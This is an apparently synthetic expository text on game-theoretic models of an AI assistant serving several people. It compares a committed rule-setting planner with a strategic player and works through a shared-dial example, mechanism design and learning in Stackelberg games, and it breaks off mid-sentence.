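# An AI assistant serving several people: committed planner or strategic player

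## One assistant, several people, and the order of commitment

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person whose preferences it does not know at first. The system's payoff is the person's payoff, which it must infer from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work uses.

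Many systems, such as a thermostat in a shared office, a recommendation service, or a scheduling agent for a team, serve several people at once. Such an assistant has to infer what each person wants and combine those preferences into one choice, and people who understand how it does this can act to influence the result. Game theory offers two models. A committed assistant fixes its rule for inferring and combining preferences before anyone acts, and follows that rule whatever it later learns. A strategic assistant is a player like the people it serves, so its policy has to be its best response to theirs, given what it believes. The two models nearly agree when there is only one person, so this section starts with the one-person game.

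### One person and a shared payoff

Chance draws a reward parameter θ, which stands for whatever about the person's preferences bears on the task. The person sees θ and the assistant does not, though both know how likely each value is. In the one-round version that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, repeat many times over, the person takes an action $a_H$, the assistant sees it and replies with $a_A$, and both receive the same reward $r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$. A policy for the person is a map $\pi_H$ from θ to actions. A policy for the assistant is a map $\pi_A$ from the person's actions to its own. A pair of policies is worth

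$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[r(\pi_H(\theta),\ \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta));\ \theta)\big].$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, and working alone would make two, for a reward of 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554) makes one of each, only to inform the robot.

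That best pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither the person nor the assistant can gain by switching policy alone. Any such switch produces another pair, and no pair has a higher J than the best one. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that this holds even when each side sees only part of the world, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) bases an equilibrium proof on the same observation.

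The best pair is also what commitment would produce. Suppose the assistant announces a policy it cannot change, and the person then picks the best reply. This is a Stackelberg game, with the assistant as leader and the person as follower. The leader looks for the policy whose best reply is worth most:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_H}\ J(\pi_H,\pi_A)\;=\;\max_{(\pi_H,\pi_A)} J(\pi_H,\pi_A).$$

Because both sides maximise the same function, the two maximisations reduce to one, and it makes no difference which side leads. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues remark that in games of common interest the optimal equilibrium is each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

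The two models do differ on the worse equilibria. Suppose the person and the robot use a reversed code, in which two paperclips are a request for staples and two staples are a request for paperclips. Given that code, a person who wants staples does best to make paperclips, and a robot that sees paperclips does best to make staples. The reversed code is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with an expected reward of about 68.3, compared with 69.3 for the natural code. A robot that could commit to a code while the person watched would choose the natural one, but equilibrium analysis alone rules out neither. So with a shared payoff, the choice of model affects only which equilibrium results.

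How two parties come to share a code is still a real problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study it with learning algorithms for repeated play. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee approaching more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's reward, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, avoid the problem by fixing a model of how a human builds houses in Minecraft and training the assistant as a best response to that model. In simulation, the assistant cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the pair finished about 80 per cent of the house, against 71 per cent for the human alone.

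### Two people and one dial

An assistant that serves two people needs a formula that combines their payoffs into one goal. Economists call this a welfare function, and the usual choice is the sum, $W = u_1 + u_2$. With only one person, $W$ is that person's payoff, but when two people want different things, it is neither person's payoff, which is why *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes the game as no longer fully cooperative.

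A dial is about the smallest example that shows the conflict. Two people share a dial with settings from 0 to 1, say the heating in their office. Each has a private ideal point, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Chance draws the two points independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the dial ends up at d, person i loses $(d-\theta_i)^2$. The assistant minimises the total,

$$(d-\theta_1)^2+(d-\theta_2)^2 \;=\; 2(d-m)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2,\qquad m=\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}.$$

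Only the term with m depends on the dial. An assistant that knew both ideal points would set the dial to their mean, leaving only the other term, which is the loss due to the disagreement itself. The squared gap between two independent uniform draws averages 1/6, so the least possible expected total loss is 1/12. An assistant's excess loss is its expected total loss above this minimum, and it equals twice the average squared distance between the dial and the mean. For comparison, an assistant that learned nothing would leave the dial at 1/2 and have an expected total loss of 1/6, for an excess of 1/12.

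The assistant does not see the ideal points. Both people report a number between 0 and 1 at the same time, and then the assistant sets the dial. Reporting adds nothing to either person's loss, and the number need not be true. Suppose the ideal points are 0.2 and 0.6. If both people report their true points and the assistant uses the mean, the dial goes to 0.4 and each person loses 0.04. If the second person reports 1 instead and the assistant treats that number as true, the dial goes to 0.6. The second person then loses nothing and the first loses 0.16, which doubles the total loss.

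The person with θ = 0.49 who made one staple and one paperclip also departed from the plain demonstration, but doing so gave the robot the information it needed and left both sides better off. The exaggerated 1 leaves the assistant worse informed and benefits only the person who showed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the one-person game to a planning problem for a single coordinator who hands a policy to each side. That reduction fails with several people because, as here, a person may do better by ignoring the policy handed out.

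Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, study a game similar to the dial. Players with private targets each report a number, a fixed formula averages the reports, and each player loses the squared distance between the average and their own target. They point out that people still use the mean in reviews, teaching evaluations and committee bargaining, although theorists have long known that it rewards misreporting. Their formula stays the same however reliable the reports are, but an assistant might reconsider how much to rely on them, depending on which of the two models describes it.

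### Acting first and committing first

In the textbook case, the leader is a firm that moves first. It commits by choosing how much to produce, and its rival sees the quantity and responds. An assistant that learns from people cannot commit this way, because it has to wait for its evidence. In both models of the dial, the dial is set last, after the people act.

The models differ in when the assistant decides how to respond to each pair of numbers it might receive. A committed assistant fixes a rule g, a map from pairs of numbers to dial settings, before the people choose their numbers, and the people know g when they choose. It then applies g even if the numbers it receives make the resulting setting look poor. A strategic assistant receives the numbers, forms beliefs about the ideal points and sets the dial to minimize expected total loss given those beliefs. An observer who saw only the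 numbers and the dial setting could not tell the two apart, but the people in the game have to know which assistant they face because that tells them what they can count on.

The committed assistant has a parallel in economics. The Fields Institute's *Introduction to Mechanism Design* (2014) presents the design of auctions and contracts as a game in three steps: a principal announces and commits to a mechanism, the agents accept or reject it, and those who accept play the game it creates. In that literature "principal" means the party who writes the rule, whereas in work on assistance games the principals are the people the assistant serves.

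Calling the people the leaders doesn't work for a strategic assistant either, even though they act and the assistant responds. A Stackelberg leader commits to a whole policy, and the follower sees that policy. The assistant at the dial sees only one number from each person, not the map from ideal points to numbers that produced it, and a person is free to use a different map from the one the assistant supposes. The model of Emmons and colleagues covers games in which the human acts first, the assistant acts first or both act together. That order is part of the description of the game, but who has committed to what is a further assumption.

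The assumption is a strong one. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. He illustrates it with a game in which the row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the other does, so the column player chooses Left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player chooses Right and the row player gets 2. Merely promising to play Down would not work, because the row player would still gain 1 by switching to Up, and the column player knows it. The row player does better still by committing to play Down with probability just over one half and Up otherwise. The column player still prefers Right, and the row player averages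 almost 2.5. Conitzer's leader is selfish, but he mentions in a footnote a line of work on a benevolent leader among selfish followers, which is closer to the committed assistant's position.

### The solution concepts

A solution concept is a test that a set of strategies must pass before a theorist will accept it as a prediction. Player i's strategy is $s_i$, everyone else's strategies are $s_{-i}$, and player i's payoff is $u_i$. The player's type, $\theta_i$, is what they privately know about their own preferences. Where types matter, $\pi_i$ is the policy that maps types to actions.

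- A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do:
$$u_i(s_i,s_{-i};\theta_i)\ \ge\ u_i(s_i',s_{-i};\theta_i)\quad\text{for all } s_i' \text{ and all } s_{-i}.$$
- In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually play:
$$u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } s_i'.$$
- In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best reply on average over the others' unknown types, under a prior that all the players share:
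$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(\pi_i(\theta_i),\pi_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i}\big[u_i(a_i',\pi_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta)\big]\quad\text{for all } i,\theta_i,a_i'.$$
- In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium players also reply optimally at every point h of the game, given beliefs μ that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies:
$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\mid h\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\mid h\big]\quad\text{for all } i,\pi_i',h.$$
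- In a Stackelberg equilibrium the leader L picks the best strategy to commit to, given that the follower F will choose from the set BR of best replies to it:
$$\max_{s_L}\ \max_{s_F\in BR(s_L)}\ u_L(s_L,s_F).$$

The concepts differ in how much the players must know. The Fields Institute slides compare two sealed-bid auctions with two bidders, each of whom privately values the item at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction the winner pays the loser's bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so a bidder needs no opinion about the other. Theorists call a rule straightforward when it gives every person a dominant strategy. In a first-price auction the winner pays his or her own bid, and in the Bayes–Nash equilibrium each bidder bids half his or her value. That bid is right only if the other bidder's value is drawn from the uniform distribution and the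 other bidder also bids half. Course notes from the University of Washington list the common prior as an assumption of the Bayesian concept, and it is the assumption outsiders most easily overlook.

Bayes–Nash equilibrium also allows threats that nobody would carry out. For example, a strategic assistant's policy could be to turn the dial to 0 if anyone shows a number above 0.9. If the threat works, no one ever shows such a number, so the policy doesn't lower the assistant's expected payoff. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out threats that are not credible because, as *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) explains, strategies must be optimal even at points that equilibrium play never reaches. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs at such points, and the version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with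 Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) allows arbitrary beliefs there. Even so, 0 is the assistant's best setting only if it is certain that both ideal points are 0, and what it knows about the other person will almost never justify that certainty. A committed assistant can make the threat credible by writing it into g.

So the strategic assistant calls for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or for Bayes–Nash where the order of moves doesn't matter. The committed assistant needs two concepts, one for its own choice of g and one for the people, who then play a game among themselves under g. If g is straightforward, the people's part is easy. Otherwise the set BR in the Stackelberg formula becomes the set of their Bayes–Nash equilibria, and there may be several. Taking the inner maximum then assumes that they settle on the one the assistant likes best. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses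 this convention, known as strong Stackelberg equilibrium, for a single follower, where it only breaks ties. It is a much stronger assumption when two people want the dial in different places.

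## The assistant as a planner that commits to a rule

A designer writes an assistant's rule once, but people use it every day. In the office with the shared dial, someone who wants 0.6 and keeps getting 0.4 will eventually ask for 1. Testing the averaging rule on the numbers people actually want would show no excess loss. But that test is a poor guide to how the rule will perform in use, because people stop reporting those numbers once they understand how the rule uses them.

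The main argument for treating the assistant as a planner is that the designer should judge a rule by the result it gives after people have adapted to it. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the theory of mechanisms as a theory of how to design games. People's information and preferences stay the same, but a new rule for turning reports into decisions gives them a new game. The designer controls only the rule and so has to work out how people will play under each candidate rule.

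Another argument for commitment is that the best result with it is at least as good as the best result without it. Suppose a strategic assistant and its users have settled into an equilibrium. A committed assistant could announce the same policy that the strategic one follows there, and the users would have no reason to change what they do. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) proves a version of this claim for designers who run a mechanism repeatedly, generalising a result that Baron and Besanko published in 1984.

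Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take the planner's view of AI systems whose decisions affect more than one person. The usual way to train such systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on many people's pooled judgments about which of two responses is better, but leaves open how to weigh people who disagree. In their version, a planner collects each person's preferences separately, applies a stated mechanism, and evaluates that mechanism by how the resulting model affects each person's welfare. They set aside the problem of estimating preferences and start from reported ones, as the dial does.

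### A choice of rule with a game inside it

Let M be the set of reports that the assistant accepts, g the rule that turns reports into a decision, and $\sigma_i$ person i's policy for choosing a report. The planner's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{M,\,g}\ \max_{\sigma\in \mathcal{E}(g)}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[W\big(g(\sigma_1(\theta_1),\sigma_2(\theta_2));\theta\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(g)$ is the set of equilibria of the game that g creates. At the dial, if the people play a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies belongs to $\mathcal{E}(g)$ when, for each person and each ideal point,

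$$\sigma_i(\theta_i)\in\arg\min_{r\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_j}\big[(g(r,\sigma_j(\theta_j))-\theta_i)^2\big].$$

The other person's policy $\sigma_j$ appears inside this condition, so the two people still play a game even though g settles the assistant's part.

Commitment doesn't determine how to solve that game. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey of the field, treats this as a separate step, in which the researcher has already said which mechanisms are feasible and now specifies the equilibrium criterion that predicts people's behaviour. Dominant strategies are easier for people to play, but few rules provide them. Bayes–Nash equilibrium admits more rules, since honesty only has to be the best choice on average. This trade-off can be quantified at the dial.

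### The mean rule, and who exaggerates

The dial figures below come from direct calculation, not from any of the papers. Under the obvious first rule, the assistant accepts any number from 0 to 1 from each of the two people and sets the dial to the average.

With a squared loss, each person wants the dial to land on his or her ideal point on average. Person 1, reporting $r_1$, expects the dial at $r_1/2+\mathbb{E}[r_2]/2$, so the best report is $2\theta_1-\mathbb{E}[r_2]$. The situation is symmetric around 1/2, so the other person's average report is 1/2, and in equilibrium each person reports

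$$r=2\theta-\tfrac12,\ \text{cut off at 0 and 1}.$$

Everyone with an ideal point below 1/4 reports 0, and everyone with an ideal point above 3/4 reports 1. If two people have ideal points of 0.2 and 0.6, they report 0 and 0.7, and the dial goes to 0.35 instead of 0.4.

Write $e=r-\theta$ for the exaggeration. The dial misses the mean of the ideal points by $(e_1+e_2)/2$. As θ runs from 0 to 1, e falls from 0 to −1/4, rises to 1/4, and falls back to 0, always at the same speed, so e is uniform between −1/4 and 1/4. Its square averages $(1/4)^2/3=1/48$. The excess loss is

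$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}[e^2]=\frac1{48}.$$

An assistant that learns nothing has an excess of 1/12, so the mean rule removes three quarters of it even though most reports are false. Exaggerated reports still carry information because people exaggerate in a regular way.

The mean rule does worse as the group grows. Li and colleagues show that in the Bayesian game a person whose report carries weight w exaggerates by a factor of 1/w, so people with less influence exaggerate more. With n people of equal weight and uniform ideal points, the equilibrium is unique and only a fraction 1/n of each person's possible ideal points lead to a report strictly between 0 and 1. In a group of ten, anyone whose ideal point is outside the range 0.45 to 0.55 reports 0 or 1, so the assistant is in effect counting votes. Extending the calculation above to n people gives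 an excess loss of $(1-1/n)^2/12$, compared with 1/12 for a dial left at 1/2, whatever the size of the group. With ten people, the excess loss under the mean rule is therefore 81 per cent of what it would be if the assistant ignored everybody.

Li and colleagues also solve the game in which people know one another's targets. If the targets all differ, at most one person reports anything other than an extreme, and the dial lands exactly on that person's target. Suppose two people have targets of 0.6 and 0.9. The second person reports 1 and the first reports 0.2, so the dial goes to 0.6. The first person reports 0.4 below their target to cancel the second's exaggeration. When the targets lie on opposite sides of 1/2, the reports are 0 and 1 and the dial stays in the middle.

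People can approach these equilibria without much calculation. The game has a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever any one person improves his or her own position. So if people take turns adjusting their reports in response to everyone else's current reports, they approach an equilibrium without learning what anyone else really wants. This is useful to the planner because it offers one explanation of how ordinary users could come to behave as the model predicts, though it assumes that they see one another's reports and adjust one at a time.

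### The revelation principle

The revelation principle narrows the planner's search over all possible sets of reports and rules for using them. Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise from a direct mechanism, which asks people for their types, in which answering honestly is an equilibrium. Economists call such a mechanism incentive compatible.

The Academy's survey gives a short proof. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which a person of type t sends the message m(t). It then constructs a new mechanism in which people report their types, and which treats a report of t′ as the old one treated the message m(t′). If a person of type t could gain by reporting t′ in the new mechanism, they could have gained by sending m(t′) in the old one, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

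Applying the principle to the mean rule makes the assistant do the exaggerating. The assistant asks both people for their ideal points, computes 2θ − 1/2 for each, cuts the results off at 0 and 1, and averages them. Given 0.2 and 0.6, it computes 0 and 0.7 and sets the dial to 0.35. Neither person gains by lying, because the assistant already applies the exaggeration that is best for each of them. The excess loss is still 1/48, so making the reports honest improves nothing by itself. The benefit to the planner is that it only needs to search among honest rules.

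The principle holds for both dominant strategies and Bayes–Nash equilibrium. But the Academy's survey points out that the honest mechanism may have worse equilibria as well as the good one. Designing rules without bad equilibria is a separate subject, which Eric Maskin opened in 1977.

The principle also depends on commitment. Myerson explains it with a trustworthy mediator, who receives everyone's reports in confidence and then carries out the announced plan. If the assistant runs the honest version of the mean rule and both people truthfully report 0.6, the rule computes 0.7 for each and sets the dial to 0.7. Each person loses 0.01, even though the assistant now knows that both wanted 0.6. An assistant free to reconsider would set the dial to 0.6. But if people expected that, the assistant would in effect be taking a plain average of their reports, and they would go back to exaggerating.

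Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, make this point in general terms. Under the revelation principle, the designer learns each person's true type, so a person may have reason to misreport if the designer can't commit to not reacting to what it learns. They trace this insight to Bester and Strausz (2001). They propose a mechanism that controls how much the designer learns as well as what gets decided, and they require the designer's later choices to be optimal given that knowledge. The planner in this section doesn't need that constraint if the assistant can keep to its rule, but whether actual systems can do so is an open question.

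### Making honesty dominant

Under the second rule, the assistant adds a fixed vote at 1/2 to the two reports and sets the dial to the median of the three. The dial therefore goes to the point nearest $r_1$ in the interval between $r_2$ and 1/2. Person 1 can't change this interval, so reporting their true ideal point gets them the nearest available setting, whatever person 2 reports. The same argument applies to person 2, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both.

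Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that their planner has the same structure. A mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can benefit by misreporting, exactly when it amounts to offering each person a menu that depends only on the other people's reports and then giving them their favourite item from it. Their model has linear payoffs, while the dial has squared losses, but the median rule also offers each person such a menu.

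The average excess loss is the same in two equally likely cases. If both ideal points lie on the same side of 1/2, the dial goes to the one nearer the middle, and its distance from the mean is half the gap between them. If they lie on opposite sides, one a distance x below 1/2 and the other a distance y above, the dial goes to 1/2, and its distance from the mean is half of |x − y|. In both cases, the distance from the mean is half the difference between two independent draws from an interval of length 1/2. The squared difference averages 1/24, so the squared distance from the mean averages 1/96, and doubling that gives an excess of 1/48.

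So the median rule does exactly as well as the mean rule when the two people know each other's ideal points, because both put the dial in the same place. In the examples above, that is 0.6 for ideal points of 0.6 and 0.9, and 1/2 for points on opposite sides. The planner gains from the median rule because one person's mistaken beliefs about the other no longer matter.

Could another dominant-strategy rule do better? Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Hervé Moulin's from 1980. When each person's payoff has a single peak, the strategyproof rules are exactly the generalised medians, which count some fixed votes along with the real ones. With one fixed vote at a, the excess loss at the dial works out as

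$$\frac1{12}-a^2(1-a)^2,$$

which is smallest at a = 1/2. Further fixed votes could only keep the dial away from the ends of its range, and that makes matters worse when both people want an end. Among generalised medians that treat the two people alike, then, 1/48 is the best available.

The dial is an easy case. The Academy's survey describes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy mechanism is a dictatorship, in which one chosen person always gets his or her favourite. That result pushed economists towards Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Wojtowicz and colleagues stay with strategyproof rules and look for good ones within their linear model. One of their rules takes a separate vote on each decision that the model will face and counts only which option a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating doesn't help. But this means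 the planner can't favour a minority that cares a great deal over a majority that hardly minds. Another rule picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. They note that finding an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem.

The survey describes mechanisms, due to Clarke and Groves, that charge each person for their effect on everyone else. In the dial example, the assistant would average the reports and charge each person the loss implied by the other's report, $(d-r_j)^2$. Each person would then bear the total loss, so honest reporting would be their best strategy whatever the other reported, and there would be no excess loss if the fees don't count. But returning the fees to the people who paid them would destroy the incentive, and throwing them away would be wasteful. An assistant for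 colleagues or a family can seldom charge its users anyway.

### Settling for honesty on average

Under the third rule, the assistant accepts only reports between 1/3 and 2/3 and sets the dial to $r_1+r_2-1/2$. Person 1 wants $r_1+\mathbb{E}[r_2]-1/2$ to equal $\theta_1$. If person 2's report averages 1/2, person 1's best report is $\theta_1$, or the nearest accepted number if $\theta_1$ is outside that range. By symmetry, reports chosen this way average 1/2, so they form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

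This equilibrium is also the only one. If person 2's reports averaged t above 1/2, person 1 would want to lower each report by t. Exactly a third of the possible ideal points lead to a report strictly inside the limits, so person 1's average report would fall by only t/3. Person 2's best reply would then average t/9 above 1/2, and t/9 equals t only when t is zero. The planner can therefore predict how the people will play without assuming that they will pick the equilibrium it prefers.

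For the excess loss, split the dial's error into one part per person, $f=r-\theta/2-1/4$, so that the dial misses the mean by $f_1+f_2$. In each third of the range of θ, f runs once at constant speed between −1/12 and 1/12. Its square averages $(1/12)^2/3=1/432$, and the excess is

$$2\Big(\frac1{432}+\frac1{432}\Big)=\frac1{108}.$$

That is less than half the excess of the other two rules.

The limits of 1/3 and 2/3 come from the planner's problem. The assistant would like each person to move the dial only half as far as the person wants, to θ/2 + 1/4 instead of θ. If the upper limit is y, the people it holds back have ideal points averaging (1 + y)/2, so the assistant would like their reports to average 1/2 + y/4. The best limit equals that average, which gives y = 2/3, and the lower limit follows by symmetry. This shows that the rule is the best of those that allow a single interval of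 reports, though a more elaborate rule might beat it.

After the reports are relabelled, this rule gives exactly the same dial settings as averaging two reports that must lie between 1/6 and 5/6, so all its improvement over the mean rule comes from excluding extreme reports. The gain is larger in larger groups. With n people and the best limits, the excess is $(n-1)^2/\big(12(2n-1)^2\big)$. For ten people, that is about 22 per cent of the excess of a fixed dial, compared with 81 per cent for the unrestricted mean.

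| Rule | What people report | Solution concept | Dial for 0.2 and 0.6 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, if people were honest | θ | none: not an equilibrium | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mean of reports | 2θ − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | Bayes–Nash | 0.35 | 1/48 ≈ 0.021 |
| Median with a vote at 1/2 | θ | dominant strategy | 0.50 | 1/48 ≈ 0.021 |
| Limited reports, $r_1+r_2-1/2$ | nearest allowed point to θ | Bayes–Nash | 0.43 | 1/108 ≈ 0.009 |
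| Dial fixed at 1/2 | nothing | none needed | 0.50 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

The third rule gives a better result than the median rule but needs stronger assumptions, because honesty is not a dominant strategy under it. If person 1 found out that person 2 had reported 2/3, person 1's best report would drop to θ − 1/6, so someone who wanted 0.6 would report about 0.43. The rule works only if people report without seeing each other's numbers and their shared idea of what others want is right. In an office where everyone knows that most colleagues like it warm, people would report lower temperatures than they want, and the calculation would no longer hold.

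The rule sometimes disappoints everybody. Two people who both want 2/3 get 5/6, because the rule must allow such outcomes to keep reports honest the rest of the time. Myerson's lecture has a well-known parallel. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks for their values and, whenever trade would benefit both, sets the price halfway between. A seller with value $0 who admits it expects to make $30, but claiming $80 brings $45. Call a seller with value $0 or a buyer with value $100 eager. When exactly one trader is eager, the symmetric plan with the highest chance of trade among those that keep traders honest still leaves the object unsold one time in six. The mediator knows then that a sale would benefit both, but if it arranged the sale anyway, eager traders would stop admitting that they were eager. Myerson adds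 that this plan, too, depends on the traders reporting separately, because a seller who knew that the buyer had admitted being eager would do better to lie.

### Learning the best rule from people who respond to it

The limits of 1/3 and 2/3 depend on the assumption that ideal points are uniformly distributed. A real designer may not know how preferences are distributed, but an assistant that serves people repeatedly can try different rules and observe the results. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, give what they believe is the first analysis of this kind of learning with several followers.

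In each of T rounds a leader commits to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over its L actions. Chance draws a type for each of the n followers, out of K possible types, from a distribution that stays the same but that the leader doesn't know. Each follower sees the leader's strategy and picks the best of A actions. The leader knows what each type would want and has to learn only how common the types are. Its regret is the total payoff it gives up compared with playing the best commitment $x^*$ from the start:

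$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x^*)-U(x^t)\big).$$

How fast regret grows depends on what the leader sees after each round. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| The leader sees | Regret of their algorithms, at most | Regret of any algorithm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Types, drawn independently | $\sqrt{\min\{L,\,nK\}\,T}$ | $\sqrt{\min\{L,\,nK\}\,T}$ |
| Types, possibly correlated | $\sqrt{\min\{L,\,K^n\}\,T}$ | $\sqrt{\min\{L,\,nK\}\,T}$ |
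| Actions only | $\min\{\sqrt{n^L K^L A^{2L}L},\,K^n\}\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{\min\{L,\,nK\}\,T}$ |

Since every bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. In the first two rows, the number of followers hardly matters when L is small. Ten followers with five types each can show up in 9,765,625 combinations, and estimating how often each one occurs would take far too many rounds. The leader can avoid this because its strategies fall into regions within which no type of follower changes its reply, and its expected payoff is linear inside each region. For a fixed L, the number of regions grows only polynomially with n, so the leader can estimate the value of every strategy at once from a moderate sample. Computing the best commitment is still hard when L is large, since the problem is NP-hard in the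 number of the leader's actions.

At the dial, the L actions would be candidate rules, such as the three above. The fit is imperfect because Personnat and colleagues assume that a follower's payoff doesn't depend on what the other followers do, and at the dial it always does. When they drop this assumption, the followers play a game among themselves under each strategy of the leader, as in the two-level problem. The bounds that use regions then fail, but the bounds of $\sqrt{nKT}$ for independent types and $\sqrt{K^nT}$ for correlated ones still hold if the leader sees types and can work out the followers' equilibrium.

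Their leader's payoff also depends only on its own action and the followers' actions, while an assistant's payoff is the people's welfare, which depends directly on their private preferences. An assistant that sees only reports can't tell how well a rule has worked without a theory of how reports relate to preferences. Their followers also think only about the current round, while a person who uses the same dial every day might accept a bad setting today to teach the assistant something useful for tomorrow.

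A leader's regret can be much higher when it doesn't know what each type of follower would want. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study this case for a single follower in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. They prove that if the leader sees only the follower's actions, every learning algorithm does badly in some game, with regret that grows exponentially in the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. With 32-bit numbers the bound is of the order of $2^{64}$. If the leader also sees the follower's type after each round, regret falls back to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when the leader has a fixed number of actions. In the games used to prove the negative result, the only worthwhile commitments lie in a tiny region, and the leader gets identical feedback everywhere outside it. An assistant setting the dial is better placed, because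 it knows that each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal point and lacks only the ideal points.

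## The assistant as one strategic player among the people

When two colleagues both want 0.6, the planner's honest rule sets the dial to 0.7. A strategic assistant that knew what they wanted would set it to 0.6, because it can't change their reports once they are in.

There are good reasons to model the assistant as a strategic player. An assistant that infers preferences by Bayes' rule and then does what seems best for everyone is already making its best reply to what it saw. Most people would describe a good assistant in roughly those terms, and the robot in the one-person assistance game behaves the same way. Commitment requires an added constraint that sometimes makes the assistant choose a setting it expects to be worse for the people it serves. If nothing enforces that constraint, people who understand the assistant have no reason to expect it to comply.

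Human decision makers are often in the same position. Kawamura (2007), in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents*, gives the example of a local authority that asks residents whether they agree with a vague proposal and settles the details after they answer. He also describes a manager who wants workers to be frank about what they can't do but may be tempted to dismiss a worker who admits it. In his view, decision makers seldom stick to a complete rule unless a contract or their reputation holds them to it, though he accepts that commitment is possible in many settings.

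The assistant is strategic but has no agenda of its own, since its payoff is still the sum of the people's payoffs. In the dial example, only the people have private information. By contrast, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an AI agent with private information about its own objective and abilities, and the human designer commits rather than the agent.

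### The game in policies

Person i has a policy $\pi_i$ that maps a type $\theta_i$ to an action, and the assistant has a policy $\pi_A$ that maps the pair of actions it observes to an action of its own. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each person's policy satisfies, for every type,

$$\pi_i(\theta_i)\in\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_j}\big[u_i\big(a,\ \pi_j(\theta_j),\ \pi_A(a,\pi_j(\theta_j));\ \theta_i\big)\big],$$

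and the assistant's policy satisfies

$$\pi_A\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i u_i\big(\pi_1(\theta_1),\ \pi_2(\theta_2),\ \pi(\pi_1(\theta_1),\pi_2(\theta_2));\ \theta_i\big)\Big].$$

The people face the same condition as under the planner, with $\pi_A$ in place of the rule g. The condition on the assistant is new, and it holds the people's policies fixed. A planner considering a different rule has to work out how people would play under it, but a strategic assistant considering a different reply does not, because the people have already acted.

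The assistant's condition is an average over the people's types, so it constrains only the replies to actions that somebody actually takes. This is how empty threats get in. Suppose each colleague has a small heater at their desk and sets it for the first hour, after which the assistant sets the room for the rest of the day. The assistant's policy is to leave the room at 1/2 if both heaters stand at 1/2, and otherwise to toss a coin and turn the dial to 0 or 1. The coin costs a person with ideal point θ

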